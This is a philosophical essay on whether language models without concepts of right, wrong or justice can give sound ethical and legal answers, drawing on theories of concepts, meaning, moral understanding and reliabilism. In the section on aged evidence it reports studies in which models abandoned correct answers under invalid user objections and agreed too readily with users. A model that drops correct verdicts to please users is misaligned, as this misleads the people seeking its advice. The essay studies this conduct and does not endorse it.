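# Whether language models without concepts of right, wrong or justice can give sound answers to ethical and legal questions

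## What the question asks

Language models are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. People ask these chatbots ethical and legal questions, and the answers are fluent and often persuasive. Many philosophers nonetheless hold that language models have no concept of right, wrong or justice, and doubt that the models' answers can be sound. The dispute draws on the theory of concepts, ethics, the philosophy of law and, increasingly, experiments with the models.

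People often ask chatbots ethical and legal questions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with Claude and found that in roughly 6% of them people wanted guidance on what to do in their own lives. It sorted these requests into nine domains, two of which were ethics and law. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, by the British legal think tank JUSTICE, reports a survey of 3,287 people, of whom 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years. Of those 1,428, 233 people (about one in six) had used a chatbot for help with it.

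Suppose someone has promised to look after her sister's children on Saturday. A friend then offers her a concert ticket, and she asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to cancel. The chatbot says it would, because her sister has made plans that rely on the promise and has little time to find anyone else. In a real legal example from the JUSTICE study, a participant described a possible medical negligence claim and asked whether the chatbot agreed with their assessment. A proper answer depends partly on whether the doctor took the care that a reasonable doctor would have taken.

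Few dispute that a language model can use words such as "wrong" and "negligent" appropriately. The disagreement is about whether a sound answer requires more than that and, if so, whether a language model has whatever else is required.

### The sceptical argument

The case against the models' answers has three steps:

1. Language models have no normative concepts, that is, no concepts for saying what someone ought to do or what is justified.
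2. An answer to a normative question is sound only if whoever or whatever gives it has normative concepts.
3. So no answer that a language model gives to a normative question is sound.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. On that view, the woman with the concert ticket has received no sound answer, even if she ought to keep her promise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, arguing that words have literal meaning only given certain kinds of intention, which language models cannot plausibly have. If they are correct, the reply about the sister has no literal meaning and so does not count even as a bad answer.

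There are two ways to reject the conclusion that language models cannot give sound answers to ethical and legal questions. One is to deny that sound answers require normative concepts, and to hold that a system's answers are sound if it gets such questions right reliably enough. The other is to deny that the models lack these concepts. Either denial is enough, though a person could make both.

The answer depends heavily on what it takes to have a concept. If having the concept of wrongness requires, say, a capacity to feel guilt, it is easy to argue that models lack the concept but hard to argue that every sound answer needs it. If it requires only the ability to classify cases as wrong or not wrong, sound answers may well need the concept, but models may well have it. The sceptic needs a single notion of concept on which it is plausible both that models lack the concept and that sound answers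 require it.

### Normative concepts

Concepts are the building blocks of thoughts, but philosophers disagree about what sort of thing they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main answers. The first, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as now standard, is that a concept is a mental representation, something like a word in an internal language, that combines with others to make up beliefs. Other philosophers, many of them following Wittgenstein, say that a concept is an ability. On their view, having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. A third group identifies concepts with the meanings of words, which they consider abstract and outside the mind. On this view, a person has a concept when they grasp a meaning, which they usually show by mastering the word's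 use.

Different views of what a concept is call for different evidence about a language model. If the concept of wrongness is a representation, researchers have to look inside the network for a state that stands for wrongness and affects the answers. If it is an ability, they can observe whether the model separates wrongful cancellations from excusable ones and infers that someone who cancels wrongfully owes an apology. If having the concept means grasping a meaning, the issue is whether a system that learned its words from text can grasp what they mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny something close to the claim that it can.

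These tests can give different results. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that it may make good sense to say that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early, although nothing in the program represents that thought. Behaviour is also hard to interpret. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, a talk from January 2026, points to the methods scientists use to study animals, infants and patients with brain injuries, and suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural mind. The same result may therefore be weaker evidence of a concept in a model than in a child.

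A concept is normative because of its tie to reasons. Concepts such as "square" and "wombat" only describe things. The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts such as courage and cruelty "action-guiding" because when one of them applies, someone often has a reason to act. A person who agreed that an act would be wrong but saw no reason against doing it would seem to have missed the point of the word "wrong". Sceptics suspect that language models miss the point in the same way.

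Normative concepts also differ in how much they describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives *wrong* and *ought* as standard examples of thin concepts, which evaluate while describing little or nothing. *Cruel* and *selfish* are thick concepts, which both evaluate and describe. A bad act is selfish only if the agent puts herself ahead of others to some degree. *Negligent* looks thick as well, because it describes a failure to take a precaution against harm and faults the person for not taking a precaution they reasonably should have. Enoch and Toh, in *Legal as a Thick Concept*, extend the idea to law in general by proposing that *legally valid* is a thick concept.

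*Just* is harder to classify as thick or thin. Williams eventually placed it between the two, because he thought it has more content than *right* but is still open to rival conceptions. Kyle, in *Justice, thick versus thin*, finds his reasons for not calling it thin unconvincing, since similar reasoning would also rule out *right*, which is as thin as any concept gets. If thickness is a matter of degree, as several philosophers now think, *just* can be nearer the thin end than *cruel*.

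The distinction matters here because text is full of description. A model might learn which acts people call cruel from their shared features, and it is unclear whether that would amount to having the concept. John McDowell and others have argued that no value-neutral expression could pick out exactly the acts that a thick term picks out, so nobody can apply the term to new cases without grasping its evaluative point. If they are right, a model that applied "negligent" correctly to unfamiliar accidents would have some grasp of the evaluation too. Their opponents think a purely descriptive term could pick out the same acts. *Wrong* would be harder to learn from shared features, since lies, broken promises and thefts have so little in common on the surface.

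### Three senses of "sound"

In ordinary use, a sound answer is one whose verdict is correct, or at least reasonable, and has the support of the considerations that bear on the case. This does not settle whether those considerations have to appear in the answer, or whether they have to be what produced it. "Sound" can mean any of the following:

- The verdict is acceptable.
- The verdict is acceptable and the answer gives good reasons for it.
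- The reasons actually produce the verdict, so that it stays acceptable as the case changes.

A program could give an acceptable verdict on the woman with the concert ticket by replying "yes, that would be wrong" to every question containing the word "promised". A language model that also mentions her sister's plans gives good reasons, but the word "promised" might still have determined its verdict, with the reasons added because such answers usually contain them. Varying the case can test this. Suppose the sister has found another babysitter and is happy with the arrangement, or the friend is dying in hospital and asks for a visit. If the verdict depended on the sister's reliance on the promise, it should now change, but it should stay the same if the only difference is that the concert becomes a football match.

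Three terms mark these differences. Moral performance means giving morally appropriate answers, however they come about. It covers both acceptable verdicts and well-stated reasons, since both are part of the output. Moral competence means giving morally appropriate answers because of the morally relevant considerations. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas et al., 2026) made the contrast between performance and competence central to research on these systems. Moral understanding, on the philosopher Alison Hills's account, means grasping why something is right or wrong in a way that lets one explain it and judge similar new cases.

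Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, separates the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them. He notes that a person may be terrible at understanding reasons and still have an intuitive disposition to do the right thing. Someone can also know perfectly well what is right and be disinclined to do it. An adviser mostly needs the ability to recognise and understand reasons, because the person who asked is the one who acts.

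Performance is imperfect evidence of competence. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a model can be right for the wrong reasons, for instance because the test questions were in its training data. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) therefore fault earlier ethics tests for concentrating on whether models can predict verdicts. They divide competence into parts that an examiner can score separately: spotting the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement and noticing when information is missing. Noticing missing information would matter a great deal in the negligence query, because the chatbot has only the patient's account.

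Saying that a model is competent in this sense is a modest claim. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish such competence from moral agency, which includes bearing responsibility for one's actions, and from moral status, which concerns whether others can wrong or harm the model itself. They add that current models lack competence if the word is reserved for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others. A model could lack all of these capacities and still give answers that depend on the right features of a case.

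The sceptical argument assumes that sound answers require concepts of right, wrong or justice, and the plausibility of that premise depends on what "sound" means. If an acceptable verdict is enough, the premise is false, since a coin toss can deliver one. It is also false if the answer must only state good reasons as well, because a copying machine can print those. The premise becomes plausible if the reasons have to produce the verdict, because it is hard to see how the unfairness of an act could shape an answer if nothing in the system registers unfairness. But this sense also narrows the conclusion, since a model's answers could still be acceptable and well argued nearly all the time, which might reasonably be enough for someone who only wants to know what to do.

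### How a model learns to answer

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, as Millière and Buckner describe it, developers run a neural network over a huge body of text and code, often trillions of words, and gradually adjust its numerical weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Given "To be or not to", the trained network might give "be" the highest probability. It can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers train it further on selected examples of good replies and then on people's rankings of rival answers, which push it towards the kind of answers people ranked highly. Developers can also use written principles in post-training. When Anthropic wanted Claude to stop agreeing too readily with people who asked about their relationships, it had the model write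 two responses to each of a set of invented scenarios, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the model followed the company's written constitution.

How a model was trained does not settle what it has learned. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model only predicts tokens because pretraining rewards only token prediction. This inference leaves out post-training and treats the training objective as a complete description of what the system does. A network might predict the next line of a court judgment better if it has picked up, in some form, what makes conduct negligent. Something comparable has happened with grammar: models that had seen only sentences with the subject next to the verb could still make the two agree when many words came between them. But the training is equally consistent with a model having learned something shallower.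 Human rankings reward whatever the raters like, so a network could be ranked highly by learning how a thoughtful answer usually sounds. The more careful sceptics whom Millière and Buckner discuss accept that models do more than recite, but think that they succeed mainly on cases close to their training examples. Researchers have to study the trained models to decide between these possibilities for moral and legal questions.

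### Sound answers without an agreed moral theory

A moral answer can be called sound even though philosophers do not agree on a moral theory. On justice, *Justice After Identity* (2026) concludes that the modern literature "supplies no uncontested algorithm", but people who disagree about theory can still agree about many cases. Kyle discusses an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a court punishes a man for something that everyone clearly understands he did not do. Anscombe thought that anyone who disputed that this was unjust "would only be pretending not to know what 'unjust' means", though she granted that English moral philosophers debated whether such a punishment might sometimes be morally right. So a chatbot that called the punishment just would be mistaken on every serious view, but one that called it morally right in some dire emergency would be taking a side in a real debate.

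Lazar's own standard uses this kind of agreement. He asks whether a model's answer is reasonable, meaning that it falls within a socially acceptable range and is well reasoned, not whether it matches the one objectively right answer. This excludes the answer that a promise to a sister counts for nothing, but leaves room to disagree about how important an occasion must be to excuse breaking one. Whole societies have found slavery acceptable, so the demand for good reasoning has to make up for the weakness of social acceptability as a test. In law, many answers are easier to check because a statute or precedent often fixes the verdict. But statutes and precedents frequently don't settle whether a doctor took reasonable care, and two competent lawyers who have read the same medical notes may disagree.

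## The view that sound answers require normative concepts

Sceptics have two arguments for this view. The first is that a model's words are not really an answer unless the right mental states lie behind them. The second is that even a meaningful and correct answer is unsound if the model gave it for something other than moral reasons. Someone who thinks that a model's words mean what they seem to mean could reject the first argument and still accept the second.

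### The argument from meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue as follows:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain communicative intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models do not have these attitudes.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for requiring intentions with ambiguity. Suppose Sita sees something in a window, thinks it is the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is the kind of bat used in sport, and they naturally take her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her intention helped to determine what "bat" meant, even though another reading was more natural to her listeners.

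Intentions also determine the meaning of words that shift with context. If Malik is five and 130 centimetres tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true only if the speaker is comparing him with other small children. Hattiangadi and Schoubye count modal verbs such as "should" and "ought" among these words. "You should keep your promise" can be a claim about what morality requires or about what would keep the peace in the family. When a friend says it, her intention determines which she means, but on their view nothing about a chatbot could determine this.

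Hattiangadi and Schoubye then generalise that, because words are only sounds or marks that could belong to infinitely many possible languages, a speaker has to latch on to one set of conventions to use them with their ordinary meanings. People rarely think about conventions, and small children cannot, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit attitudes. Sita implicitly intends to say that a mammal is stuck in the window if her thought about the mammal explains her words.

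They give several reasons to think that models fail even this fairly modest requirement. Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which often do not match meaningful units of language. "Bat" gets the same vector (the list of numbers that the network computes with) whichever kind of bat the writer had in mind. The same type of network can process protein data or brain scans, so nothing in its design marks its inputs as language. Training rewards the prediction of tokens, so any implicit beliefs a model has would be about which tokens go with which. The choice of each token is also partly random, whereas Sita, when she gives someone directions to New York University, chooses only between different ways of saying what she already believes.

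This half of the argument is weaker. The vector for "bat" is the same in every sentence only at the input. Each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind these chatbots, revises a token's vector using the surrounding tokens, so "bat" in a sentence about caves soon has a different vector from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. This undercuts the claim that the model's vectors cannot separate the two meanings, though it doesn't show that the model intends either. The point about training looks like what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, since it treats the training objective as a full account of what the trained system does.

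Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of implicit attitudes also makes the dispute partly empirical. They describe an implicit belief as consisting of internal units that correspond to the things the belief is about and whose properties vary systematically with the properties of those things. They describe an implicit intention as a connection from these units to behaviour. Researchers can look for such units in a trained network.

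### Meaning without intentions

Many philosophers of language would reject the requirement for intentions. Semantic externalists hold that facts outside a speaker's mind determine what her words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen, whose argument Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, imagine that Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false, but she still refers to Peano when she repeats the claim. Mandelkern and Linzen think this is because she picked up the name from people who use it for Peano, and that a model trained on those people's writing can refer to him in the same way.

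Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name's reference requires an intention to borrow it. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person is not using the name to refer to Napoleon. Cappelen and Dever propose an account without attitudes, in which a system can refer to whatever was the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of men are called Muhammad. If the dominant source for the name were a famous boxer, then on this account a model telling some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

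The objection works against that theory, but other theories of meaning remain. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) draws on Evans's idea that a name's meaning depends partly on a community's practice of using it, and on Millikan's idea that a word's meaning depends on the history of its reproduction. Under both theories, a model's outputs can be meaningful even if the model has no communicative intentions. The paper grants that such intentions might be necessary in some cases, and notes that much of the recent debate is about context-sensitive words. If that is right, "negligent" could keep the meaning that generations of lawyers have given it when a chatbot produces it, but this is less certain for "should", which is context-sensitive.

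Another reply draws on conceptual-role theories, which hold that a word gets its meaning from the role the associated concept plays in a person's reasoning. In the simplest case, to mean *and* by "and" is to be disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of them from "A and B". A language model's outputs can follow this pattern too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that an electronic circuit can have the same structure, giving a high voltage only when both inputs are high, without expressing the concept *and*. They hold that the pattern amounts to the concept only if propositions take the places of A and B, and they have already argued that models express no propositions. Their response therefore depends on the earlier claim about attitudes and gives no new reason to accept it. It also concerns logical words, whereas a conceptual-role theory of "wrong" would probably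 tie the word to action as well as inference.

### What the concession costs

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from chatbots. Suppose an ant crawling in sand happens to leave a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window". The ant has asserted nothing, but a passer-by will automatically read the trail as a sentence, in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning she reads into it "ersatz meaning", and think that people read chatbots' replies in the same way. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it replies that a bat is a mammal that can fly, she takes "bat" to mean the animal, because only that reading makes the reply relevant and likely to teach her something. She can gain a true belief this way, and even knowledge. They add that this would not be knowledge from testimony, since nobody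 has testified, and leave open how it arises.

The concession greatly weakens the sceptical conclusion. The woman with the concert ticket reads the chatbot's reply as saying that cancelling would be wrong because her sister is relying on her. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, she has supplied this meaning herself. But the claim she is considering is either correct or incorrect, and the reason either supports it or doesn't, so the answer as she reads it can be sound in the ordinary sense. If the natural reading of a chatbot's outputs is reliably sound, the argument from meaning shows only that the chatbot asserts nothing, and its users may still get good advice. The argument also applies equally to non-moral outputs such as train directions, and few people would ignore correct directions because they had only ersatz meaning.

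Ambiguous answers are harder to interpret when the question is moral. Someone asking about flying mammals knows that sports equipment can't fly, which helps her choose the right reading of "bat". Someone who asks a moral question because she doesn't know the answer has less to go on. If "you should go to the concert" could be about her duties or her enjoyment, she may choose the reading that suits her. But her question usually makes clear which is relevant, and she can always ask a follow-up.

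### The argument from reasons

The argument from reasons does not depend on any theory of meaning. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Semler (2025) concludes that existing AI systems are not moral agents, partly because they respond to moral reasons only in a rudimentary way. On her account, a system responds to moral reasons only if it is sensitive to morally relevant features, recognises them as moral reasons and controls its behaviour accordingly. A system can be sensitive to such features incidentally. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner avoids hurting people by steering round them, just as it steers round furniture.

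Semler thinks that chatbots fail to recognise moral reasons because their post-training rewards the kinds of answers that human raters ranked highly. When ChatGPT declines to write something sexist and explains that sexism is wrong, Semler thinks the reason it recognises, if any, has more to do with the low rankings that raters gave such text than with the wrongness of sexism. If raters had ranked sexist answers highly, ChatGPT would have produced them.

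She compares ChatGPT to a man who holds back a sexist joke only because the women present would refuse to speak to him afterwards. His reason for keeping quiet is not a moral one, and she argues that the same is true of all ChatGPT's reasons.

The man holds back only because his audience would object, so he has no reason to do so among people who would laugh. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, recalls a similar example from Kant, in which two shopkeepers give their customers the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. The self-interested shopkeeper has no such reason to be honest with a customer who will never notice or come back. Motives of this kind lead people to act well in ordinary circumstances but don't stop them from acting badly in others.

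Raters can likewise prefer morally worse answers, for instance when they share a prejudice or like being reassured. If they prefer answers that tell people they deserve a night out, a model that responds to what raters like will tell the woman with the ticket to enjoy the concert, even though a model that responded to her sister's situation would not.

Hills calls an action morally worthy if it is right and the person does it for the right reasons. The self-interested shopkeeper's honesty is not morally worthy, even when it is right. Someone who wants advice has little need for her adviser's conduct to be morally worthy, but she does need the advice to stay good when approval and morality diverge. This is the part of Semler's argument that bears on soundness.

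A model's ability to state moral reasons does not refute the argument, as Semler points out in discussing the Defining Issues Test. People taking the test rate a list of considerations about a moral dilemma, and their ratings place them on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development. Microsoft researchers found that GPT-4 reached the most advanced level, which they compared to that of graduate students. Semler replies that the dilemmas resembled familiar ones that could have been in the training data, and that producing a reason does not show that the reason shaped the verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives her some support. All 13 models it tested gave justifications mostly at Kohlberg's two highest stages, but some attached these justifications to low-stage choices, as a model might well do if it had learned how advanced moral reasoning sounds.

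### Moral understanding

Semler also argues that models lack moral understanding, and here she relies on an account that Hills set out in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). To understand why an act is wrong, on this account, a person has to judge that it is wrong and judge why, be correct about both, and have six abilities. In the case of the concert ticket, the act is cancelling, and it is wrong because the sister has relied on the promise and has little time to find anyone else. Some of the abilities need a similar case as well. Suppose a man has promised to drive his neighbour to a hospital appointment, and the neighbour has turned down another lift as a result. A woman who understands why cancelling is wrong can do the following:

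1. **Follow someone else's explanation.** When a friend says that her sister has made plans around the promise, she sees how this counts against cancelling.
2. **Explain it in her own words.** She might say that her sister is counting on her and that it is too late to ask anybody else.
3. **Draw the conclusion from the reason.** Told only about her sister's plans and the lack of time, she concludes that it would be wrong to cancel.
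4. **Draw the conclusion in a similar case.** Told that the neighbour has turned down another lift, she concludes that it would be wrong for the man to back out.
5. **Give the reason when told the conclusion.** Told that it would be wrong to cancel, she picks out her sister's reliance on her and not, say, the price of the ticket.
6. **Give the reason in a similar case.** Told that it would be wrong for the man to back out, she points to the lift that the neighbour turned down.

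Hills thinks each of these abilities is necessary for understanding and suspects that together they may be enough. They separate understanding from merely having heard the right explanation. In one of her examples, Mary has thought hard about vegetarianism and tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. If Mary is right and Eleanor believes her, Eleanor knows why eating meat is wrong. But she can't say whether it is also wrong to eat fish, or animals kept in better conditions. Sceptics in effect think a language model is like Eleanor, except that it has heard an enormous number of explanations.

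None of the six abilities involves feelings or good motives. If a model had all six, a sceptic who accepted Hills's account could object only that it cannot make judgements at all. Semler thinks that existing systems lack mental states, but she sets this aside and argues that they only appear to have the abilities, particularly those of giving explanations and handling similar cases.

The philosopher Paulina Sliwa thinks that Hills puts too much weight on reasoning and explanation. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), she argues that moral understanding is the ability to acquire moral knowledge. Her example is Julie, who is honest and kind and reliably does the right thing because she responds to the relevant features of a situation. Sliwa thinks Julie has deep moral understanding even if, when asked to explain herself, she just shrugs and says that it was the right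 thing to do. Experience can also produce understanding without reasoning. George Orwell wrote that he saw how wrong it was to cut a healthy life short when he watched a condemned man in Burma step around a puddle on his way to the gallows.

Sliwa attributes the difference between Mary and Eleanor to how much each knows. Mary can tell apart many ways farming might be cruel, and she knows which of them occur. Eleanor knows only that some kind of cruelty occurs. If Eleanor learned enough from Mary over many conversations, she could come to understand why eating meat is wrong.

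Sliwa's account supports both sides of the debate about language models. On this account, fluent explanation, which models are good at, is neither necessary for moral understanding nor a guarantee of it. But Sliwa also allows that moral understanding can come from testimony, and a model's training text contains more moral testimony than anyone could read in a lifetime. What hearers learn from testimony, however, depends in Sliwa's view on which possibilities they can already distinguish. A doctor who hears that a friend died of small cell carcinoma learns more than a layperson does. In the extreme case, a hearer learns only that some sentence is true, without knowing which truth it expresses. Sceptics might say that a model could learn no more than this from its training text.

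Sliwa also holds that moral knowledge is a mental state and involves moral concepts. On her account, then, nothing could have moral understanding without such concepts. Sceptics can draw on this account, but they still have to show that language models lack the concepts.

### Whether training settles what a model responds to

Semler's case against ChatGPT relies heavily on how it was trained. She considers the objection that children are also scolded and praised, yet nobody concludes that adults respond only to praise and blame. She answers that children develop a capacity to reflect critically on moral principles, and that systems trained by pattern recognition and human ratings do not seem able to acquire it.

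If this answer is right and critical reflection makes the difference, then training with praise or ratings does not settle the question by itself, and the sceptic has to show that the trained model lacks the capacity for it. No training signal is identical with morality. Parents can be wrong, and so can a grader that compares answers with written principles, as in some of Anthropic's training. If learning from a fallible signal meant responding only to the signal, people would not respond to moral reasons either.

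Semler's claim about sexist answers shows that ChatGPT would have turned out differently if raters had preferred sexist text. It does not show that ChatGPT avoids such text only to please raters. Many people who now condemn slavery would have accepted it if they had grown up among slave owners, and this does not show that they condemn it only to please their neighbours. A better test keeps the trained model as it is and changes the situation. The man with the sexist joke would tell it if the women left, so researchers can tell a model that everyone present enjoys sexist jokes and see whether it still declines to tell one. They can also remove the sexism from a joke while keeping most of its wording, to see whether the model is reacting to the sexism or to certain words.

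The raters affect the model's answers only through its weights, which their rankings shaped during training. We cannot tell from those rankings whether the trained network predicts approval, detects sexism or relies on some cruder cue. The man in Semler's example has a definite belief about how the women will react. If ChatGPT resembles him, something similar must happen inside the network, and its training history makes this possible but does not establish it.

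The sceptic can still point to a difference between children and language models. Children experience unkindness and broken promises themselves, and Sliwa argues that such experience makes people better at recognising wrongs. A language model learns only from text and ratings, so it may be more likely than a child to learn a feature that merely accompanies wrongness in its training examples.

### Which of the evidence has aged

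Semler finished her thesis in January 2025 and drew mainly on experiments from 2023 and 2024. Several of these tested multi-step reasoning. In one, models had to complete sentences such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", which requires identifying the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recalling his mother. They often failed, especially at the second step. In another, models multiplied short numbers almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero as the numbers grew longer. Semler also cited early studies of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. These studies found that its improvement did not extend reliably to longer and harder problems.

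Later models can complete long mathematical proofs, so a general inability to combine steps is no longer a good reason to deny that they reason about moral cases. This evidence was always rather indirect, since many people with sound moral judgement are poor at long multiplication.

In another experiment, Wang, Yue and Sun (2023) found that models often gave up correct answers when users objected, even if the objections were invalid. It is too early to call this finding outdated, since Anthropic's work on stopping Claude from agreeing too readily with people who asked about their relationships suggests that a related problem persisted into 2026. The finding also bears more directly on Semler's argument, since a model that drops a correct moral verdict because the user is displeased behaves much like the man with the joke.

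Semler's claim that models cannot reliably pick out what makes an act wrong is now in dispute. In 2025 Kilov and colleagues found that several models did significantly worse than people when the morally relevant features were hidden among irrelevant details. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) attributes such results partly to the method, arguing that open-ended questions did not elicit everything the models could do and that the human-written marking schemes missed some reasonable answers. Marking schemes written by frontier models included 83–89% of the considerations in the human ones. This is good evidence that the models can identify moral considerations, but not that those considerations determine their verdicts.

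Semler's philosophical premises do not depend on these experiments, so better scores would not refute them. She holds that stating a reason differs from acting on it, that agreement with morality is fragile if it rests on something else, and that a moral agent must recognise moral reasons as moral. She later uses the last premise to argue against delegating moral decisions to AI systems.

That last requirement is plausible for agents but harder to defend for advisers. The man who keeps his sexist joke to himself may know that it is sexist and why sexism is wrong, but not care. If a friend asked him whether the joke was acceptable, he could give a correct answer with good reasons, provided he had no motive to mislead. Since someone can have moral concepts without moral motives, we can't conclude that a system lacks the concepts just because it lacks the motives. But a person asking the man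 for advice would still want to know what else he was trying to achieve, because it might give him a reason to mislead them.

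## The view that reliability is enough

On the view that reliability is enough, an answer to a moral or legal question can be sound, and worth relying on, however it was produced, as long as the system that gave it gets questions of that kind right often enough. People can rely on a thermometer for the same reason. If its readings are nearly always right, it doesn't matter that it has no motives and no concept of heat. Someone who holds this view can therefore grant the sceptic's claim that language models have no normative concepts.

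### Process reliabilism

The view draws on process reliabilism, a theory of when beliefs are justified. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. He proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that causes it. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it from far away, because people make fewer mistakes about what they see up close. The process need not be perfect, and the believer need not be able to defend the belief, so a person who has forgotten the good evidence they once had for it can still be justified.

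Even good reasoning often gives false conclusions when its premises are false. Goldman therefore requires only that a reasoning process give mostly true conclusions when its premises are true. By this standard, a chatbot could be reliable about medical negligence even if it sometimes gave a wrong verdict because the patient had misremembered what the doctor did.

Applying the theory to chatbots extends it beyond what Goldman proposed, since he counted only processes inside the believer's own nervous system. He also discussed a case similar to relying on a chatbot, in which someone believes whatever an infallible Pope asserts. The process would be perfectly reliable, yet Goldman thought that we would not regard the resulting beliefs as justified. So even a reliabilist may hold that the woman with the concert ticket needs some reason to think the chatbot reliable before she is justified in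 believing its answer. But the answer could be sound even if she had no such reason.

### Speakers and instruments

A speaker vouches for what she tells people, and they can blame her if she was careless or lied. Some philosophers think listeners may trust speakers by default. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses Tyler Burge's principle that a person may accept what others present to him as true unless he has stronger reasons not to. Such trust can end quickly. In one of Goldman's examples, a man resting in a parked car with his eyes closed hears someone nearby describing the passing traffic. He may reasonably believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

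A kitchen scale asserts nothing, but it is worth relying on because its readings vary with the weight on it, and people can check this with known weights. If a chatbot is also an instrument, it matters much less whether its words amount to assertions. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that people can gain knowledge from outputs that have no literal meaning. But chatbots are unusual instruments because their readings come as advice in plain English. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources of information and concludes that chatbots present a new challenge.

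The pocket calculator is the best example for the reliability view. Someone who types in 17 + 25 gets 42 and can rely on it, although the calculator has no concept of number. Engineers arranged its circuits so that patterns of voltage correspond to digits and change in line with the arithmetic. Its answers also meet a version of the most demanding standard of soundness, since the numbers entered produce the result, and changing one of them produces the correct new result. The calculator therefore refutes any general principle that sound answers require concepts of their subject matter. A sceptic who wants to keep the principle for ethics has to explain why ethics differs from arithmetic.

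Engineers could build an adding circuit because mathematicians can state the rules of addition exactly. Nobody can state the rules for wrongness exactly, so an instrument for answering moral questions would have to become reliable in some other way.

### Predicting what people judge on reflection

A language model without moral concepts might give reliable answers by predicting what people would judge if they thought carefully about a case. What they would judge is a factual matter, and the model need not have any view about what is right to predict it, just as a polling company's program can predict how a town will vote without having political views. Text contains an enormous number of moral judgements. Advice columns, court judgments, novels and online arguments about who behaved badly often describe a situation in detail, give a verdict and explain it, and some also record second thoughts.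 To predict such text well, a model has to continue a story about a broken promise differently if breaking it left someone stranded.

The method can fail because the system mispredicts people's reflective verdict or because that verdict is wrong. Suppose the system predicts the verdict correctly in 95% of yes-or-no cases, and the verdict is right in 95% of them. If the two kinds of error are independent, the system is right about 90% of the time, including the few cases in which both errors occur and cancel out. Better prediction cannot correct a verdict that people get wrong on reflection.

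Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, explains that text can give a model the results of centuries of writers correcting one another, but not the means of making new corrections. He compares two sources of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". When a calibrated laboratory test produces it, logs, standards and later checks can expose a mistake. When a model produces it from text alone because such numbers suit that kind of report, nothing about the sample can correct it. The moral case is similar. A model's answer can reflect what people have learned about broken promises, but it will not take into account that the sister was relieved to have her Saturday free unless somebody supplies that fact.

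### The jury theorem

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 could provide part of the reason to expect the judgements recorded in text to be right. It concerns a group that settles a yes-or-no question by majority vote. It assumes that each member is more likely than not to be right, and that the members judge independently, so that one member's mistake does not make another's more likely.

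If three judges are each independently right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with a chance of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, which adds 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than a single judge.

With 101 judges the gain is much larger. On average about 61 of them are right, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is roughly two standard deviations below average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, then by the same calculation the majority is right about 2% of the time.

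Pretraining rewards a language model for giving high probability to the continuations that are common in a given context. Although this is not a vote among writers, it should partly cancel out mistakes that they make in different directions. A model could therefore judge better than the typical writer it learned from. Mistakes that most writers share would remain, and could even become more consistent.

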